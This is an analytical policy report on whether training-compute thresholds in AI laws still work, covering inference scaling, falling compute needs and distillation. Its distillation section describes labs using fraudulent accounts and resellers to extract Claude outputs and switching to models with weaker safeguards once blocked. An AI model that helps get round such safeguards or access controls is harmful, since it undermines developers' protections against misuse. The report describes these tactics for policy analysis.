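Adding inference to the count, the most obvious repair, would make a model's total depend on how popular it is. An ordinary chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP, answering a billion queries a day at 10^14 operations each, would pass 10^26 in under three years without becoming any more capable. The malicious user's thousand queries would increase B's total by only a hundred-thousandth. The developer could not know before training whether the law would apply, and nobody can count the inference done on downloaded weights. Ord objected in the Forethought essay that this would shift the law from regulating dangerous objects to regulating how people use them.

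A combined score would avoid the popularity problem by measuring compute per query. Taking A's usual inference as the baseline, Ord's rule gives A a score of 26 and B a score of 25 + 0.7 × 2 = 26.4, so a trigger just below 26 would cover both. But the result depends on how much inference compute the regulator assumes. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP and run with 100,000 times the baseline would score 26.5, although on most tasks it would have stopped improving long before that point. The factor of 0.7 is also an average over tasks with very different returns to inference compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a single exponent is less stable than a set of exponents for different tasks, checkers and methods. Measuring where each model levels off on each task would already require the regulator to test its capabilities.

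Ord also suggested keeping 10^26 for all models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models with post-training that prepares them for heavy inference. The rule would be easy to apply in advance and would cover B. It would also cover gpt-oss-120b if most of the roughly 5×10^24 FLOP used to train it went to pretraining. Because reasoning is now a standard feature, the lower figure would in practice become the main threshold, and many more companies would have to comply. Ord conceded that the rule would add complexity and make the threshold less clear.

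*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes keeping the threshold and changing the duties. It describes three gaps. Threshold decoupling means developers can match frontier models by combining training below the threshold with heavy inference. Evaluation staleness means a safety test at one level of inference compute is weak evidence about the same model at a higher level. Reasoning opacity means outsiders often cannot see a model's chain of reasoning, and the visible chain may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

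Proposed reforms address each gap by having providers declare the maximum reasoning budget per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum, and log full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. Caparelli Piochi suggests adding these requirements as technical annexes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Ord, that code already requires developers to account for inference when they assess a model.

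These reforms would improve the testing of models in the EU's strictest class but do little about B. The EU act requires providers of general-purpose models below the threshold to document their training and testing, but only providers of models in the strictest class must evaluate them for systemic risks. The paper's main example of decoupling is also weaker evidence than it appears. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, matched the reported performance of o1. But o1 is also a reasoning model, so inference could explain the match only if R1 used much more of it than o1 did. Efficient training is at least as likely to be the explanation.

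*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical feasibility of twenty controls on inference, from counting tokens to shutting down a running deployment. It finds that providers already use the technology for fifteen of them commercially. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, for example, report reasoning tokens separately for each request, so they could comply with a rule on declared budgets. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings and agreed exactly on five.

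But the controls depend on the provider's cooperation. Ansari judged none of them adequate against a state that runs models itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, and the ratings assume that a commercial company runs it. A malicious user who buys B's answers through such a company would face identity checks, rate limits and logs, but would largely escape them by running B on a rented or private machine. Monitoring every query also intrudes on ordinary users' privacy far more than monitoring a few training runs does.

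Rules could also apply to large inference clusters. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second. B's mass service would need slightly more than that even at perfect efficiency, and A's would need about a hundredth of it. The rule would cover B if a company offered it to millions of people, but not if someone ran a thousand queries on one chip. The company could also split the work among smaller sites to stay under the threshold, because inference, as Ord notes, needs far less centralized hardware than training.

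Operations per second is also a poor unit for inference, which depends heavily on how fast chips can reach memory and exchange data. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that includes both speeds. In November 2026, Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw compute could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, which would have loosened a cluster threshold set in operations per second by the same factor. Legislators would need a new unit and regular updates to the number.

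Such a rule would also reach companies with nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists recommendation systems, image generation and smaller language-model companies among the likely users of the compute that frontier labs don't use. For now, regulators could tell inference from training by their different computational signatures, but Ansari warns that the difference may fade as the two kinds of work converge.

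### How far inference can replace training

Defenders of training thresholds can point to the cost of serving many users as one limit on substituting inference compute for training compute. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Heavy reasoning by every agent would reduce those numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* forecasts that, on current trends, access to frontier capabilities will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller models.

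This limit matters for companies but hardly at all for a malicious user with only a few problems to solve. Even for companies, it will change because prices fall quickly. If the cost of a given result falls even 27-fold a year, a query that is too expensive for ordinary customers today may be affordable next year. A's queries would get cheaper too, so B would still be at a disadvantage in a mass market.

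The other limit is the quality of the underlying model, and it applies to everyone. A model that almost never finds the right approach gains little from more attempts, and one that cannot judge its own work gains little from search. This explains why the larger of the two gpt-oss models pulled ahead on scientific programming when both got more tokens. It also means the threat to the thresholds comes mainly from models one or two orders of magnitude below them, and much less from the thousands of small models far below.

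Whether training compute still works as a threshold depends on the aim of the law. SB 53 aims to cover frontier models, and inference at deployment has not by itself defeated that aim. Leading developers can add inference to their largest models too, and models with more training compute scored higher at every budget in the 2026 data. How much training compute the current leaders used is a separate question, because more efficient training methods could put their models below the threshold even without extra inference.

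A legislature would need a lower threshold if it instead wanted to cover every model that heavy inference can raise to the level of one trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the measured exchange rates, a threshold of 10^25 would cover models that need up to about 25 times as much inference to catch up. Ord's more extreme example would require 10^24. Either threshold would also cover more companies that pose little danger. The EU's threshold is already 10^25, and the Commission can designate individual models below it.

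Training compute is the wrong basis for a law that aims to catch dangerous uses of a model. The same weights may be harmless at 10^14 operations per query and dangerous at 10^18. Training compute is the same in both cases, so no training threshold can separate them. A law with that aim would have to apply to whoever runs the model, and it would still miss people who run it on their own machines.

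## Are frontier models now trained below the legal thresholds?

Heavy inference can raise a model trained below a legal threshold to the level of one trained above it. More simply, a developer can keep a strong model outside the law by training it below the threshold. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took far less than 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in the California, New York and Illinois laws, two of which had not yet taken effect.

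### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish gave an upper limit on training compute for most models but no total for any single model. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing a follow-up post, reports that this limit covers reinforcement learning and other later stages as well as pretraining. That makes it close to what California counts.

The European total for the same models could be higher, because the European Commission adds up the compute used for successive versions of a model and for private synthetic data. According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published an essay on the same day, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that discussed the total for a single training run.

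The word "most" allows for exceptions among the largest models. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter who estimates the size of models from prices and chip specifications, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Opus is a smaller line than Fable, and he guessed that the frontier models below the threshold were Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0. If so, the law would still cover Anthropic's strongest public models. But Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26, and after the disclosure he halved the number of chips he assumed had trained them. Outside estimates like his can easily be several times too high or too low.

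McCandlish's ceiling also applies only to released models. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Anthropic's next model may be much larger. Nesov guesses that its pretraining, which Anthropic has postponed by at least six weeks, will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold.

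### Estimates for other developers

Leading developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors, so the evidence comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more compute for each full generation. The estimate only compares the two models, so GPT-5 could have been above or below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

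Epoch AI also found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Outsiders usually estimate that GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 FLOP, which would put these models below 6×10^25. Many leading models were therefore probably already under the American threshold when California adopted it in September 2025.

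Some developers used more compute. If Ord's figure for the pretraining of xAI's Grok 4 is right, and its reinforcement learning used about the same amount, the total was about 2×10^26 operations.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a higher figure on 30 November 2026. He criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, McCandlish's statement showed that 10^27 is far too high for several models that had recently led the field. Sacks's figure may still be right for the largest runs at some companies.

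### Why strong models need less compute

Reinforcement learning explains part of the change. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, so tripling the later stages added little to the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could use the techniques behind reasoning models to get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch AI believes OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because competitors were gaining on it and experiments at the larger size would have taken too much time and compute.

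Models with the same pretraining show how much the later stages can add. OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, which credits 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Scores are less comparable between the two companies than among the Sonnets, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

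These gains took unusually little compute at first, but that could not last long. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute equals pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling it doubles the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5.

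The timing of the gains also suggests a single jump at each company. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and links the change to reasoning models. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist attributes that acceleration to OpenAI and finds a similar one at Anthropic only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

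Kaplan gives more weight to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability from the same compute. Kaplan says this progress has been so fast that it now accounts for most of the growth in capability, and that a model's total compute has become a much worse guide to its ability than its pretraining loss. Anthropic's loss curve supports this. Although Opus is the smaller line, three months of better methods gave Opus 5.5, from September 2026, a lower loss than Fable 5 from June (0.243 against 0.250) and a higher capability score (177.4 against 169.9).

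OpenAI's pretraining seems to have improved quickly too. Radar Digital reports that the independent evaluator METR estimated the company's pretraining loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs would also lower the loss, so the estimate doesn't isolate algorithmic progress. METR found no equivalent acceleration in capability scores.

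### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose that a certain level of ability takes C FLOP to reach today, and that better methods divide this requirement by r every year. It falls below a threshold T after

t = log(C / T) / log(r) years.

Nobody outside the companies knows the current value of r. For language models before 2024, the usual estimate was about 3. Nesov guesses that the pretraining improvements of 2026 also gave about a factor of 3. Epoch AI attributes a saving of about tenfold to reasoning techniques, and that saving arrived within roughly a year, so 10 is a reasonable figure for an exceptional year.

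| Compute needed today | Threshold | Time until it falls below, r = 3 | Time until it falls below, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 1.0 year | 6 months |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 10^25 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

Nesov uses the first figure for Fable 5, and Sacks uses the second for leading models. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 gains about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

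A small developer might take longer than the table suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help in large training runs but do little, or even harm, in small ones. A saving that Anthropic measures near 10^26 may therefore be much smaller for a developer training at 10^24. On the other hand, r could rise. McCandlish expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, according to Lorica.

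The table shows how long a threshold keeps covering a fixed level of ability. SB 53 instead targets frontier models, whose abilities keep rising. When training a model of a given ability takes less compute, leading developers can use the compute they save to train a stronger one, and their totals may stay above the threshold for years. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, though those runs often did not produce the best models.

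Kaplan doubts that leading developers will have to keep increasing the size of their training runs. As AI research becomes more productive, a developer that sets no limit on its own pace might stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26. Cost would not be the reason, since Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^26 is less than 1% of that. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but Kaplan also stresses how much compute research needs for experiments and synthetic data. A threshold on a single training run does not cover the experiments in which a developer finds ways to train with less compute.

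### What each threshold covers

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 3.5×10^24 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5×10^24 | No | No |
| o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Below about 6×10^25 | Probably | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Probably | No |
| Grok 4 | About 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | About 1.5×10^27 | Yes | Yes |

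A threshold of 10^25 would thus add some of the best models of the past two years, along with many weaker ones. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies that by the end of 2028 it would cover about twice as many models as a threshold of 10^26. If other developers become as efficient as Anthropic, fewer models than forecast will pass 10^26, and those that do may be the least efficient.

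Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 without clearly outperforming the best rival models, several of which, including o3, used less compute than Behemoth. A legal threshold set between the compute used for o3 and for Behemoth would cover Behemoth but not o3.

Falling prices make the 10^25 FLOP threshold a weak filter on its own. At the rate of decline that Heim and Koessler assumed, the cost of such a run would have dropped from about $7 million in 2024 to about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford.

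### The dispute over 10^25

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework's safety duties would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that a spokesperson described as representing the framework's proposals (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

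Anthropic's main reason is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss very capable models. McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one the rules missed because they relied on that threshold. McCandlish added that Anthropic had called 10^26 only a starting point when it supported SB 53. The framework acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may keep falling, and suggests lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

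McCandlish also argued that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models are likely to fall between the two thresholds. It can't check this because it doesn't know how much compute its competitors use. But the company has some credibility on this point because it is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models.

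Sacks had attacked the draft bill in an October post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In his 30 November remarks, he added that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers, and that the rules would therefore help established companies against their rivals.

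This is a strong objection to a rule whose only condition is a compute threshold. A start-up can train a model with 10^25 FLOP for a few million dollars, and a safety programme designed for the largest companies could cost it as much as the training.

The proposal's condition on developer size answers most of Sacks's objection. With that condition, the rules would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Sacks is partly right that the rules would "eventually" reach start-ups, because successful ones may pass $500 million in revenue, but by then they would no longer be the small firms he wants to protect. It is harder to say whether Congress would keep the condition. If it kept the 10^25 threshold and dropped the condition on size, Sacks would be right.

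Almost any company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and trains its own general-purpose models will pass the compute threshold of 10^25, so the size condition decides which developers the law covers. The compute threshold mostly decides which of their models count, and it excludes companies that earn a lot from AI products without training large models.

### A new number or a broken anchor?

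SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer captures all the frontier models the law aims to cover, since some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it. Training one model above the threshold can still make Anthropic a frontier developer under the law, but the duty to publish a report on release applies only to models above the threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would repair most of the damage for now. It would probably cover the missing Claude models again, and a size condition would exempt most of the ordinary developers that the lower threshold would also cover. The EU already uses 10^25 and lets the Commission add models by hand, so it doesn't need to change anything because of this disclosure. A 10^25 threshold would still miss some models, most clearly DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of o1 with about a third of that compute. If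 several leading models were like R1, compute would no longer be a reliable basis for the threshold. The threshold would also cover Llama 4 Behemoth, a weaker model, but including one such model does little harm.

How long a 10^25 FLOP threshold would cover models as capable as Anthropic's frontier models of 2026 depends on how much compute those models took, which Anthropic has not disclosed. Assuming the compute needed to match them falls threefold each year, a developer could do so below the threshold in a little under two years if they took 8×10^25 FLOP, or in about four months if they took 1.5×10^25. A legislature needs these totals for each model to choose a threshold or decide whether any threshold would work, but none of the American laws discussed here would require Anthropic to report them for models below 10^26 FLOP.

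The disclosure matters more for proposed treaties that limit training, because they rely on governments finding every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN called it "really bad news" for them, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Nesov replied that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov estimates that a model as capable as Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP even with the newest methods. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10^24, a hundred times lower. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, that margin would last about four years, and if it fell tenfold, two years. A ban starting at 10^27, the highest figure among the proposals, would allow such a model today.

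## What does distillation do to thresholds and access controls?

A developer needs even less compute if it can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the model being trained is the student. Leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation causes problems for thresholds when a student gains abilities that its training compute would not predict, and for access controls when a company that cannot buy advanced chips benefits from training that someone else did on them.

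### Two ways to train a student

A language model chooses each token from a distribution over many thousands of possible tokens. It gives every token i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value makes the token probabilities more even. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at T = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at T = 2.

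In the first form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A standard version of the loss is:

L = (1 − a) × H + a × T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

H is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer, p_i and q_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The second term is zero when the distributions match, and the factor T² keeps that term's influence roughly steady when the temperature changes. A high temperature raises the probabilities of the teacher's less likely choices, so the student can learn which wrong answers were nearly right. But the developer needs the teacher's full set of scores for every token, which in practice usually means having its weights.

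In the second form, the student learns only to predict text that the teacher has written:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, applied to different text. Computing it doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so any customer who can ask the teacher questions can collect the training data.

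A teacher model can also help train a student without writing any of its training text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek tested the text-only form when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned six smaller open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had largely written. It also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, and a model of the same family and size distilled from R1 did much better.

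*s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025), published later that month, used far less material. The researchers chose 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000 and collected written reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the chips' peak speed, that is at most 2.5×10^19 operations, about 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold. Making the model reason for longer at test time raised its mathematics score from 50% to 57%.

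| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | The teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| s1, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 56.7% | 59.6% |
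| The model s1 started from | Before the 1,000 examples | 26.7% | 49.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 in mathematics but was nine behind in science, where a model also has to know many facts. Size mattered too, since the smallest student had the same teacher and did far worse. Similarly, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview in mathematics (57% against 45%) but trailed it in science (60% against 73%). A thousand examples can teach a model to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knows, but they contain too little text to teach it much science.

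Both experiments started from models that Alibaba or Meta had already pretrained at great expense, so their tiny budgets cover only the last step. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation is also limited as a method of pretraining. When a teacher model already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute and did worse beyond it. That amount was higher for larger student models.

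The newest evidence concerns much stronger teachers but is less open. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments produced significant gains in coding, agentic work and reasoning from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected, but it gives no scores. It also reports that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The s1 result makes this plausible, because its science score rose by more than ten points after training on mostly mathematical examples. If Anthropic is right, blocking a teacher's dangerous answers will not stop a student from acquiring dangerous abilities. The student also lacks the safeguards that the developer built around the teacher.

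Anthropic says that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American developer's best model before releasing GLM 5.3. That open-weight model wrote working attacks on Firefox in Epoch AI's test. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much of GLM 5.3's hacking skill came from distillation.

### The compute that distillation uses

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data towards a student's training total. For distillation the amount is tiny. Suppose a teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, writes 10 billion tokens. That would be enough for 800,000 examples of 12,500 tokens each. Writing them takes about two operations per active parameter per token:

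2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^10 ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP

Generating the text takes less than a ten-thousandth of 10^25 FLOP. Training a student the same size as the teacher on that text once takes three times as much compute as generating it, about 2×10^21 FLOP. Both steps together would stay below even the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would start under MIRI's proposed treaty.

Assuming more computation doesn't change the result. If the teacher had ten times as many active parameters and the developer kept only the best of ten answers, generation would take 7×10^22 FLOP, still under 1% of the EU's threshold. The formula also leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues show that attention computation grows with the length of the text, but it would have to multiply the total by thousands to matter. To reach 10^25 FLOP by generation alone, the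 teacher in the first example would have to generate about 135 trillion tokens, nine times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on.

Counting the compute spent on synthetic data therefore cannot push such a student over a compute threshold unless its own pretraining has already brought it close. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to pretrain, and distilling ten billion tokens into a similar model would raise the total by less than 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 3×10^24 FLOP would cover that student, but it would also cover every model of the same size trained without a teacher.

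How much this matters again depends on the law's aim. A student is usually less capable than its teacher, so a law that targets the frontier, like SB 53, can deliberately exclude most students. If a law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of dangerous ability, training compute doesn't work as a threshold where distillation is common, because strong students use about as much of it as ordinary models.

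### Counting the teacher's compute

Legislators could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's. If all of it counted, s1, a university model fine-tuned on 1,000 answers from a Gemini model, would have inherited all of the Gemini model's training compute, and a hobbyist who fine-tuned a small model on a chatbot's replies might count as a frontier developer. Counting only a proportional share would add too little. If a teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and generated 10^15 tokens over its lifetime, a student trained on ten billion of those tokens would inherit only 10^21 FLOP.

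A minimum quantity of teacher text, such as a billion tokens, would exempt hobbyists, but the student's developer would still have to know the teacher's total, which companies rarely publish. A developer that obtained the text by fraud would be unlikely to declare it, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check whether anyone has used distillation to get round a threshold. The rule would work best for a company that distils its own models, because it knows both totals, but such a company usually already has duties for the teacher.

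The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a second way for a model to qualify as a frontier model. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the definition covered any model that a developer made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This clause relied on the model's origin and compute cost instead of adding up FLOP.

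The details would have let most of the cases in this section escape:

- The New York State Senate's text defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" in which a larger model trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning with a teacher as grader may not be supervised learning. A student as large as its teacher would fall outside the definition, and so might one that is clearly weaker.
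- The teacher had to be a frontier model itself, with more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute behind it. If Vladimir Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, so their students would not have counted.
- The bill's duties applied to large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company with a single $6 million student would have had none.

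Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, so the clause was briefly law but never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation route when it aligned the definitions with California's. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not mention the teacher model, so a student model now counts as a frontier model in New York only if its own compute passes 10^26 operations.

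### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

The strongest evidence of distillation comes from the developers of the teacher models, who can see who is querying them. OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and collected its models' answers, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

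In June Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, which it said had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports. By September the numbers were much larger, and Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
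|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two. It says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies as training data. Some of those requests contained surveillance records and working passwords.

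Even Alibaba's campaign would add little to a compute count. If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 370 billion active parameters, generating all the tokens would have taken about 6×10^23 FLOP, or 6% of the EU's threshold.

The accused companies have said little in the coverage. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the technique is common, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it is not illegal. But neither point addresses the allegations of false identities and stolen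 payment cards.

Anthropic competes with these companies, campaigns for chip controls, and keeps the account data behind its attributions private. Separate evidence from Reuters partly supports Anthropic's claims. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job notices and government documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output to train domestic ones in increasingly sophisticated ways.

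The exchange counts are good evidence of how much effort each lab made, but weak evidence of how much it benefited. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are few compared with MiniMax's 13 million, but s1 more than doubled a model's mathematics score with 1,000 examples.

### Countermeasures

American developers have responded mostly by restricting access. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect extraction, shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies, and bans accounts in groups once it has traced them to one organisation. It may also ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which is less useful for training a student model.

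These measures have had some effect. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cyber skills from its Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to a rival American developer's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Alibaba likewise switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. One company's defences therefore push distillers towards the least protected good model, and a rule to stop them would need to cover every developer with a model worth copying. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) was already pessimistic about stopping distillation in July.

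Later reporting suggests that the pressure is slowing some companies. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Whether chip controls still bind

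The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Distillation could weaken those controls, as Anthropic argues, by letting Chinese developers build on American training runs. Anthropic also argues that much of the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories came from American models, so people are wrong to take it as proof that the controls have failed. It adds that the controls limit distillation too, because distilling at scale needs advanced chips.

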